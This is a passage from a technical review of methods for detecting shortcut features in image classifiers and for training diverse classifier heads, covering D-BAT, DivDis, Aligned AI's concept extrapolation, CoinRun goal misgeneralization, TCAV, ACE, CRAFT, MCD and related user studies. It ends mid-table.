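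### How many images should the classifiers disagree on?

D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, including bright tanks and dark forests, where a brightness classifier and a tank classifier should agree. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of images on which the two features conflict. They prove that the correct pair of classifiers is guaranteed to minimise D-BAT's penalty only if the mix rate is 100%. For DivDis, the two features must be independent in the unlabelled images, which means a mix rate of 50% if the classes are balanced.

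In practice, mismatches may be much rarer. If only 10 of the 100 unlabelled photographs were mismatched, five of each kind, the mutual information between a perfect brightness head and a perfect tank head would be about 0.53 bits. DivDis would penalise this correct pair, and the heads could reduce the penalty by misclassifying some photographs.

The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation is designed to avoid this by encouraging disagreement on only some of the images. The user estimates a minimum mix rate, such as 10%. With 100 unlabelled photographs and two heads, A and B, the algorithm selects the five photographs for which A is most likely to predict "tank" while B predicts "no tank", and the five for which the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to make those predictions more confidently, ignores the other photographs, and repeats the selection as training continues. The correct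 pair of heads isn't penalised as long as the estimate isn't too high.

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, which includes the mismatched training images. In the table, the percentage after the algorithm's name is the assumed minimum mix rate.

| Method | Birds correct | Backgrounds correct | Birds correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
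| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The background column matters if the aim is to understand a shortcut as well as avoid it. At the 50% setting, Aligned AI's algorithm learned one head that followed the bird and another that followed the background fairly cleanly. DivDis had a head that followed the bird almost as well, but none of its heads followed the background nearly as well. In a tank experiment, a head that cleanly followed brightness would make it easier to interpret the images on which the heads disagree.

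The comparison with other methods is less certain. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis on Waterbirds, depending on tuning, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported overall accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT. Differences in tuning and data may explain the lower figures here, but Aligned AI partly funded this comparison, so an independent one would be useful. The results in the table also apply only if someone can match each head to the right feature, which the researchers did with test labels.

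Even the algorithm's own result depends heavily on the setting. At 10%, the algorithm barely beat ordinary training on the worst group. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to choose the setting without labels, but admit that their threshold is somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree over an irrelevant feature. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise finds that such methods are very sensitive to which unlabelled images they receive.

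*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train models that disagree with each other without a separate unlabelled set. This probably wouldn't fix the tank detector, because brightness and the presence of a tank never conflict in the detector's 100 training photographs.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

Aligned AI's most detailed early result came from a video game. In CoinRun, an agent (a program that learns by trial and error) starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made the game resemble the tank problem. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent would miss it and run to the end of the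 level.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent in this way on 100,000 levels. They then let their own agent explore 50 new levels, with the coin in random places and no reward. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation used this exploration to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

The researchers tried two ways of using these functions. One agent, which they call "prudent", maximised the average of the two functions. For the other, a person looked at two images, each showing what one function rewarded, and picked the correct one. They tested every agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

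| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| Coin reward, chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement, based on margins over random movement to the right of 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. The success rate rose by about 12.6 points, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

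Its behaviour is more convincing than the percentages, because an agent that always runs right will collect many coins by accident. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the other agent turned back to get the coin.

According to the paper's abstract, the method also uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the prudent agent, but the 71.70% result depended on a person's choice. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) describes the algorithm as testing for itself which objective best fits the new data, but that isn't what the paper reports. Levels without rewards can show that the coin isn't always at the wall, but not which of the two the designers wanted the agent to reach.

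### Explaining a detector or replacing it

Aligned AI's algorithm trains new classifiers, whereas ACE describes one that has already been trained. An engineer using Aligned AI's algorithm could therefore get a working tank detector without finding out what was wrong with the old one.

Training new classifiers can still help explain an old one if the old one is part of the comparison, as it was in Aligned AI's tank experiment. D-BAT suits this well because an engineer could use the Army's detector as the original model and train only the new one. With DivDis, both heads are new, and neither has to behave like the Army's detector. A head that follows brightness would show that the training data allow this shortcut, but the engineer would still need to check whether the Army's detector gives the same answers on dark tanks and bright forests.

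## Can a concept-based method reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Someone who suspects that a detector relies on brightness can darken a few pictures of tanks and see whether its answers change. The researchers in the tank story suspected nothing, so they needed an explanation that would alert them to the shortcut. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether existing methods can provide one. In its example, an engineer receives a finished network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

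### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or tell ten dog breeds apart. To create a shortcut, they altered the training images of only one class by pasting in a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut, using a measure they call the spurious score:

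score = P(answer is class j after adding the signal | answer was not class j before)

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. If a network gives 200 untagged hand X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag changes 180 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

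Like CaCE, the score measures the effect of an intervention, so the researchers knew which networks relied on which signal. They left out networks that scored between the two thresholds, where weaker reliance would presumably be harder to detect.

### What TCAV detected

The researchers compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | Explanation of | Compared with | A good method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
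| Known signal | Reliant network, images with the signal | An ideal explanation that marks only the signal | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | Reliant network, images without the signal | Normal network, images without the signal | Low similarity |
| False alarm | Normal network, images with the signal | Reliant network, images with the signal | Low similarity |

The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations produced for ordinary images with a network that relies on a shortcut and with a normal network. If the explanations are similar, an engineer who doesn't already suspect the shortcut has no reason to look for it.

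Whether TCAV can reveal a shortcut depends on someone including the signal among the concepts. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were the parts a radiologist inspects, such as the finger joints and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues collected 325 images for each concept, fitted each CAV 100 times, and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether two sets of scores differed.

TCAV detected a network's reliance on the tag or the stripe when that signal was tested as a concept, but it missed reliance on the blur even when blur was tested. When only the ordinary concepts were tested, the scores of reliant and normal networks didn't differ significantly for any of the three signals. A network could therefore depend almost entirely on a hospital tag while its scores for wrists and finger joints looked normal.

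The lack of a significant difference in these tests doesn't prove that the scores were the same, especially with so few concepts. The known-signal result is also reported oddly. By the paper's definition, a significant difference from the ideal explanation should count as a failure, but Adebayo and colleagues count it as a detection. They probably compared the network that relied on the signal with a normal one instead.

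Still, the blur result shows a new kind of error. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, TCAV gave a high score to a colour that the network ignored, but here it missed a signal that changed at least 85% of the network's answers.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms than feature attribution. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1 and unrelated ones a score close to 0. The simplest heat maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that ignored it. With scores this close, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the network used it.

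### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

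| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Reliant network, not told | Reliant network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the network that relied on one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for someone who doesn't already know what to look for.

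The ratings are slightly more favorable to TCAV than that. People who hadn't been warned gave the reliant network a 3 with TCAV and a 4 without an explanation, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. With TCAV, the warning lowered the rating by one point for both networks, so the gap between them was one point with or without the warning. The warning may therefore mainly have made people stricter. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and a 3 wouldn't stop anyone from deploying the classifier.

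Whether someone recommends a model is an indirect measure of whether they have noticed a shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Does ACE remove the need to guess?

The study tested TCAV. ACE finds its own concepts, so it could in principle return a cluster of hospital tags to an engineer who had never thought about tags. This would work only if the tags formed a cluster and the engineer recognised what it showed.

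Adebayo and colleagues checked part of the first condition by running ACE's segmentation step on their altered images. The segmentation didn't isolate the stripe or the blur, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried.

A tag that appears in 25% of the photographs is probably too rare for ACE to find with its standard settings. With 50 photographs, the tag appears in 12 or 13. If each of the three segmentations isolates the tag once in each of these, ACE gets at most 39 clean pieces. ACE would discard a cluster of that size because it is below the minimum for a cluster from so few photographs. This estimate is pessimistic, because pieces that contain the tag and some of its surroundings might join the cluster too.

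The red square that Sauter and colleagues planted did form a cluster, but its single, uniform colour makes it easy for SLIC to isolate. ACE may miss a shortcut with a complicated appearance, even if the shortcut occupies its own small patch.

Of the three signals, blur is the most similar to darkness. Neither is an object or has an outline for SLIC to follow, and ACE's preparation of the pieces obscures both. Enlarging a small piece makes it blurry even if the original was sharp, and the grey padding reduces the difference between bright and dark pieces.

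The blur experiment differs from the tank example in two ways. The researchers blurred only the background, so the shortcut and the object occupied different pixels, whereas darkness also covers the tank, which makes darkness harder to separate from the object. However, TCAV can detect reliance on brightness if it has the right direction, as Pahde and colleagues showed with their brightened X-rays. TCAV's failure on blur is therefore weak evidence that it would miss darkness if someone thought to test for it.

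### Faults that ACE noticed but couldn't identify

Sauter and colleagues are more optimistic about ACE than Adebayo and colleagues are. They conclude that it can discover biases in microscope images unless the bias depends on location. Other researchers had argued that methods like TCAV are unsuited to finding unknown biases, but Sauter and colleagues consider this argument refuted.

Part of the argument is a comparison with heat maps. For the network that had learned to tell two image collections apart, the heat maps highlighted the lower edge of the image. This was misleading because the difference in brightness and colour between the collections affected every pixel.

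They also planted two faults without adding anything to the images. For one network, they halved the chance of drawing a tumour sample during training. For another, they left out slides that showed the reticular dermis, a deep layer of healthy skin. For both networks, ACE returned one significant concept for cancer. It returned four for healthy tissue with the first network and five with the second. For a network trained on all the slides, it returned four concepts for cancer and one for healthy tissue.

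A network that mainly looks for healthy tissue is suspicious, because pathologists recognise this kind of cancer by its own features and healthy tissue by their absence. However, Sauter and colleagues admit that the charts for the two faults were too similar to tell apart without further information. They also had sound networks for comparison, which an engineer with one questionable detector wouldn't have.

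The evidence is also thin. The network with too few tumour samples was trained on a collection of 60 slides, with only about ten kept for testing. Sauter and colleagues chose the number of clusters by trial and error. Too many clusters gave duplicates, and too few gave mixtures that were hard to interpret. They had expected ACE's charts to be more intuitive than heat maps but found some of them confusing, and they left the study of clinicians' reactions to later work.

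### Can people recognise the shortcut?

Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features a network used. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Colour and shape shared the same pixels, as darkness and the appearance of a tank do in a dark photograph of one.

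The researchers could change one feature at a time, so they knew how much the network relied on each.

| Feature changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of the change in score that the feature explains |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing the animal's colour moved the score fairly predictably towards one animal or the other, while changing the background flipped some answers but in no consistent direction.

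Sixt and colleagues then showed 240 people one of three displays. The first group saw automatically discovered concepts, each as a row of example images with the relevant regions highlighted. The second saw pictures gradually altered to change the network's answer. The third saw 50 images arranged in columns by the network's score, with no explanation. The third group identified the relevant features better than the first, and about as well as the second.

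The concepts came from matrix factorisation rather than the clustering ACE uses, and Sixt and colleagues designed the images to be difficult for existing methods. The study is still the most relevant to the tank problem because it tested discovered concepts against a shortcut that overlaps the object.

People can also miss a shortcut when they look at a grid of examples. In an earlier study with similar images, *Two4Two* (2021) reports that 43% of 30 participants noticed the colour bias from a simple display of examples, while 83% correctly said that the network used the position of the limbs. A grid of the 100 tank photographs would work even less well, because it would show bright photographs of tanks at one end and dark photographs of forest at the other, and most people would assume that the detector had sorted them by whether they contained a tank.

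In the largest recent study that includes ACE, *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited people online and analysed the answers of 465. Participants saw images with the network's answers and one type of explanation, then predicted the network's answers on new images without explanations. The researchers divided each group's average accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a value of 1.00 means the explanations made no difference.

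| Explanation | Husky or wolf (detecting bias) | Otter or beaver (unfamiliar cues) | Kit fox or red fox (network's mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

ACE made practically no difference to how well people predicted the network's answers on the husky task, which resembles the snow experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. Geng and colleagues' own method helped much more. It blurs regions of an image until one of the network's internal features switches off, then shows people the region responsible. The husky result suggests that visual explanations can teach people how a network behaves, but that ACE's do this poorly. However, predicting answers isn't the same as naming a shortcut, and no independent group has repeated the comparison yet.

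Other studies from 2025 don't test whether people can discover a shortcut unprompted. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people named concepts and picked out images that didn't belong, in tasks much like the quizzes in the original ACE paper. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had people mark undesirable concepts in a model, then retrained the model without those concepts. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose by up to 26%. However, the instructions explained shortcuts in advance, with wolves and snow as the example.

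### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply to Adebayo and colleagues that people may fail to notice a shortcut even though the explanation contains evidence of it. They first object to the three similarity measures, which are hard to interpret and use different units for different methods. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000.

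Their alternative replaces the human observer with a trained classifier. For each artefact (a small square, a stripe, or random noise added to every pixel), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so guessing gives 0.5.

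The study tested heat maps, a concept-based method called CME, and a method that finds influential training images. Each cell in the table below gives the results for two datasets of shape images, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Artefact | Heat maps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
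| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, including those for noise, which covers the whole image, as darkness does. Concept methods scored lowest overall, partly because a perfect concept detector gives the same output for both kinds of network when the artefact is absent. In a simulation where half the images lacked the artefact, even an ideal concept method scored 0.75.

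On 3dshapes, the classifier identified networks that relied on the artefact at least 98% of the time, even from heat maps of images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that distinguished these networks. With concepts instead of heat maps, the accuracy on such images was between 56% and 65%.

This shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as reliant on the shortcut or normal, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it. The tank researchers had one detector and no labelled examples of faulty ones. CME's concepts also seem to have included the artefact itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that must discover it.

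### Searching without a human observer

Several methods from 2026 are meant to pick out suspicious concepts automatically. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts inside an image classifier and looks for concepts that are active together with a class's main concept. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had identified with human help. Both are separate objects from the class itself. Being active together is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than a change in the network's answer.

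*S²COPE* (2026) describes its concepts in words, so nobody has to interpret a cluster of image fragments. In a collection of 29,967 skin images, coloured calibration stickers appear with harmless lesions. The method produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without any prior information about the stickers. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on stickers by inserting one into images of malignant lesions that it had labelled correctly, which made it misclassify 74.9% of them. After they filtered the training data and retrained the classifier, inserting a sticker still made it misclassify 59.9%. Phrases can also describe a whole picture, so a method of this kind might produce "sunny scene" for the tank photographs, but the experiment on skin images didn't test this.

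*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* uses the classifier's mistakes. Its method finds concepts in patches of images, then takes each misclassified image and shifts its activation in the direction that would correct the answer. A concept is suspicious if this correction tends to add it to images that the classifier wrongly rejected and remove it from images that the classifier wrongly accepted. The bias score is

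S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the net share of wrongly rejected images to which the correction adds the concept, and E_FP is the net share of wrongly accepted images from which it removes the concept. For the brightness detector, a dark tank is wrongly rejected and a bright forest is wrongly accepted. If the correction added brightness to 80% of the dark tanks and removed it from 70% of the bright forests, brightness would score 0.75, well above the paper's threshold of 0.55.

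On Waterbirds, the concepts above this threshold mostly showed background. The method also recovered colour as the shortcut in coloured digits, where colour and shape overlap. It did less well on CelebA, where the shortcut for hair colour was the person's gender. No concept had a correlation above 0.4 with gender, perhaps because gender is not confined to one patch of the face. The method could miss darkness for the same reason.

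The method also needs mistakes to analyze, and the tank detector made none on its original photographs. The method would have had many after the Pentagon commissioned new photographs, when people could see that the detector was failing but did not yet know why.

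## Do later methods of finding concepts separate correlated features better?

Many methods since 2019 also find concepts without human labels, but replace ACE's weakest parts, such as the grey padding and the clustering. Most of them look for a small set of concepts that can reproduce the network's activations or its answers. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it matches the network closely. But if brightness and tankiness always vary together, one combined concept reproduces the activations as well as two separate ones. A method can therefore be more faithful than ACE without separating the two any better.

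### Mixtures instead of clusters

ACE puts each piece of a photograph into exactly one cluster, so a piece can't count as both "hull" and "bright". Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clusters with mixtures. Their method, ICE, runs the network on whole photographs and collects the activation at every position in a late layer. In ResNet-50, one of the networks they explained, a photograph has 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each. ICE stacks these activations into a table V, with one row per position, and looks for two smaller tables that minimise

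‖V − SP‖, with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each row of P is a concept, in the form of a direction in activation space. Each row of S gives the amount of every concept at one position. Because no number may be negative, concepts can add up but never cancel out, and the technique is known as non-negative matrix factorisation.

ICE doesn't cut photographs into pieces, so it needs no grey padding, and the activation at each position can reflect the light in the surrounding scene. Both changes should make darkness easier to detect.

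Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness across all 1,000 ImageNet classes by replacing the network's activations with reconstructions built from the concepts and checking whether its output changed. Clustering, their stand-in for ACE, was the least faithful. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, was the most faithful, and non-negative factorisation came close. With 30 or more concepts, reconstructions from these two methods lowered accuracy by only 2–5%.

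The two-neuron layer from earlier shows why a good match isn't enough. With brightness as the first number and tank shape as the second, sunlit hull is at (0.8, 0.9) and sunlit leaves are at (0.7, 0.1). ICE scores a concept by multiplying its direction by the class weights, which are (2, 0) for the brightness detector. Here are two possible pairs of concepts.

| Concepts | Hull as a mixture | Leaves as a mixture | Error | Importance |
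|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (1, 0) and shape (0, 1) | 0.8 brightness, 0.9 shape | 0.7 brightness, 0.1 shape | 0 | 2.0 and 0 |
| Leaves (0.7, 0.1) and hull (0.8, 0.9) | 1 hull | 1 leaves | 0 | 1.4 and 1.6 |

Both pairs of concepts reproduce every activation and the detector's score exactly. An engineer given brightness and shape would learn that only brightness matters, but one given leaves and hull would see "hull" ranked as the most important concept, even though the detector ignores tanks.

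The objective gives no reason to choose one pair over the other. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such factorisations are generally not unique. They also say that the ban on negative numbers encourages zeros in both tables, but that doesn't help choose between these pairs, because one has its zeros in the concepts and the other has them in the mixtures.

The features can be separated only because leaves are bright but aren't tanks. If the photographs showed only hull, in varying amounts, every activation would lie on one line through (0.8, 0.9). A single concept would fit them all, and a second couldn't reduce the error. Photographs of dark forest don't help, because dark leaves at (0.2, 0.1) equal about 0.18 times leaves plus 0.09 times hull. A dark tank at (0.2, 0.9) would help, because no non-negative mixture of leaves and hull can produce it, so those two concepts would no longer fit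 all the activations.

### CRAFT's crops and masks

CRAFT applies the same factorisation to square crops, which it enlarges without padding. It selects images by the network's prediction instead of their label, because Fel and colleagues want to explain the network, not the people who labelled the data. This makes no difference on the 100 tank photographs. On a wider collection, the brightness detector would also classify sunny forests as "tank", and an engineer who looked at the selected images would see the problem before CRAFT computed any concepts.

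CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and records how the network's output Y varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A concept's Sobol index is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when every mask except the concept's own, Mᵢ, stays fixed. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. The index measures the size of a concept's effect but not whether the concept raises or lowers the output, whereas a TCAV score counts only the sign. The index also doesn't depend on a derivative at a single point. When Fel and colleagues added or removed concepts in order of importance, the network's output changed faster with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order.

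But better scores don't correct a bad set of concepts. For the brightness detector, a crop that is half hull and half leaves averages (0.75, 0.5). With brightness and shape as the concepts, the output is 1.5 times the brightness mask, so the indices are 1 and 0. With leaves and hull, the output is 0.7 times the leaves mask plus 0.8 times the hull mask, so the indices are 0.43 and 0.57. Both results are correct for the concepts used. Reducing "hull" lowers the tank score because it also reduces the brightness that the concept contains.

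CRAFT could also help by splitting concepts into sub-concepts. In late layers, a network tends to merge everything it associates with a class, so properties that were distinct in earlier layers may become a single concept. CRAFT can take the 10% of crops in which a concept is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. In a test with 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people, both groups chose the sub-concept over its parent about 75% of the time when asked which fitted a crop better.

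An earlier layer of the tank detector may well represent brightness separately from shape. But the crops in which "hull" is strongest would all show sunlit hull, and would differ much more in which part of the tank they show than in brightness. The sub-concepts would therefore likely be treads and turrets.

Fel and colleagues also tested how well people could predict a classifier's answers after seeing explanations. A score of 1.00 again means the explanations made no difference. On the husky and wolf task, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heat map 1.34 and ACE 1.15. In the later study by Geng and colleagues, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did slightly worse on a similar task than people who saw none. Each group found that its own method worked best, so CRAFT's advantage remains uncertain.

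We can't infer much about tanks from either result, because snow and a husky occupy different parts of a picture. The coloured block animals of Sixt and colleagues are a closer match to the tanks. In that study, concepts from matrix factorisation helped people less than a plain grid of images.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept by a single direction. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents each concept by a subspace of one or more dimensions. "Wheel", for instance, could cover several directions for different kinds of wheel.

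MCD collects activations from every position, as ICE does. It then expresses each activation as a combination of as few others as possible and groups activations that appear in one another's combinations. Each group's concept is the subspace spanned by the main directions in which its activations vary. A final subspace contains everything the concepts leave out.

MCD can then split any activation φ into one part φˡ for each subspace. If w is the list of class weights in the last layer, the contribution of concept l to the class score is φˡ · w. These contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues also measure how much of the classifier the whole set of concepts covers, which they call completeness:

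η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all the concepts. A value of 1 means the concepts cover everything the last layer uses for that class. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced completeness earlier, with a measure based on accuracy.

Applied to the brightness detector, the formula gives these values.

| Concepts | Completeness |
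|---|---|
| A line through shape, (0, 1) | 0 |
| A line through hull, (0.8, 0.9) | 0.44 |
| A line through brightness, (1, 0) | 1 |
| One line through hull and one through leaves | 1 |
| A single plane that contains both brightness and shape | 1 |

Tank shape alone correctly gets a completeness score of 0, but the plane gets a perfect score even though it combines the two features that the engineer needs to separate. MCD could easily return such a plane. Pieces of hull vary in shape, and also in brightness because one side of a tank is often in shade, so together they would spread over both dimensions.

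Vielhaben and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They aim to recover the concepts that the model has learned, which they say need not match the factors behind the data. They deliberately leave out any mechanism that would push the concepts towards known ones, because it could make a model seem easier to interpret than it is. This is a reasonable choice for a method meant to be faithful to the model, because if a network has learned "sunlit tank" as a single concept, an explanation that splits it in two would misdescribe the network.

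Vielhaben and colleagues compared MCD with other methods by painting over concepts in order of importance and recording how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They used ten ImageNet classes and measured the fall against the share of pixels removed, so that methods with large concepts had no unfair advantage. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE, which suggests that MCD ranks concepts more faithfully. However, a method can also do well on this test by failing to separate concepts. They warn that a method could in principle get the fastest fall by treating the whole object as one concept, and the versions of MCD with perpendicular concepts behaved much like this, finding only one relevant concept per class.

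### Cleaner outlines

Grobrugge developed HU-MCD to make MCD's concepts easier to understand. It cuts up the images with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines drawn by people. It makes the classifier ignore the area outside each piece at almost every layer, instead of padding the piece with grey. It then groups the pieces and scores the concepts as MCD does.

In a study, 41 people viewed images that each had one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

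| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that people could recognise | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts that people recognised and described in a unique way | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

ACE did far worse here than in the original paper's odd-one-out quiz, where people scored nearly perfectly, probably because this task requires them to distinguish concepts within a single class. MCD had beaten ACE on faithfulness, but people made the fewest correct matches with its concepts because many of them looked alike. People made the most correct matches with HU-MCD, which also beat ACE when Grobrugge tested faithfulness by removing or adding concepts, so concepts can be both faithful and understandable.

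HU-MCD also found human hands as a concept for the class "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. Like the basketball jerseys that ACE found, the hands have an outline. In the tank photographs, the Segment Anything Model would cut out the tank accurately, but the cutout would include the sunlight on it. Removing the grey padding would stop ACE's distortion of brightness, but more accurate segmentation can't isolate a property that has no outline, such as sunlight.

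Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), a 2026 method by Bianchi and colleagues, instead uses the network's activations to decide where to cut each image. It starts from the image's feature maps, which show where each channel of a layer responds. ABC sorts these maps into three to eight groups, averages each group into one map, and segments that map instead of the photograph. From each averaged map it keeps the segment that best covers the most active 5%, then crops a rectangle around it. Finally, it factorises the activations of the crops, as CRAFT does.

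In a matching game with three options per question, 216 people scored 94.9% on ABC's concepts and 69.3% on CRAFT's. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers removed concepts and measured the effect on the class score. ABC's concepts are therefore clearer to people but not much more faithful to the model.

A map that responds to the brightness of a whole scene could be high almost everywhere, but ABC would still crop only the area around its peak. An engineer would then see a patch of sky or a sunlit piece of armour. A crop chosen using the network's own activations may therefore not show the property that caused them.

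ABC also has an optional step that merges two concepts if the cosine similarity of their CAVs is above 0.85. For the class "volcano", this sensibly combined two groups showing clouds and smoke. But Nicolson and colleagues found that when two features always occurred together in training, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Even if ABC found brightness and tank shape separately in such a network, this step would probably merge them.

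Merging could also help. In the two-neuron example with dark counterexamples, sunlit leaves and sky have the same CAV, so ABC would combine them. An engineer who saw leaves and sky in one group might ask what they have in common.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers rarely know which concepts a network uses, so Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, built six synthetic datasets of printed characters. In the AB dataset, every image contains a plus sign and either an A or a B, and the letter determines the class. A network that has learned the task should rely on at least one of the letters and ignore the plus sign.

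They used the datasets to test their own method, also called ECLAD. It describes every pixel by the activations at its location in several layers, from early to late, and clusters the pixels of all classes together. To score a concept for a class, it multiplies each pixel's activations by the gradient of the class score and adds up the products. It averages the result over the concept's pixels in images of the class, then subtracts the average over its pixels in all other images. Finally, it divides by the largest score of any concept.

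Using early layers and clustering all classes together should both make darkness easier to detect, as they would in ACE. The scores also keep the sizes that TCAV discards. The two-neuron example gives the scores below if each cluster appears only in the tank photographs.

| Cluster | ECLAD score, brightness detector | ECLAD score, tank-shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Sunlit hull | 0.89 | 1.00 |
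| Sunlit leaves | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The ranking for the brightness detector follows the brightness of the clusters. The difference between the detectors is easy to see, whereas TCAV gave all three clusters 1.0 for the brightness detector. ECLAD still has no cluster for brightness itself, and both reports would reassure an engineer who looked only at the hull.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared ECLAD with ACE and with ConceptSHAP, the method from the 2019 paper on completeness. They used two measures. Representation correctness is based on the distance between the pixels of a concept and those of the character it should match. Importance correctness is

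(average importance of matching concepts − average importance of the rest) / highest importance

using absolute values. It equals 1 if a method gives full importance to the concepts that match a relevant character and none to the others. A method that scores everything alike gets 0. To put ACE on this scale, they converted a TCAV score of q to 2q − 1.

On one network trained on AB, the methods found the following.

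| Method | Found A | Found B | Found the plus sign | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
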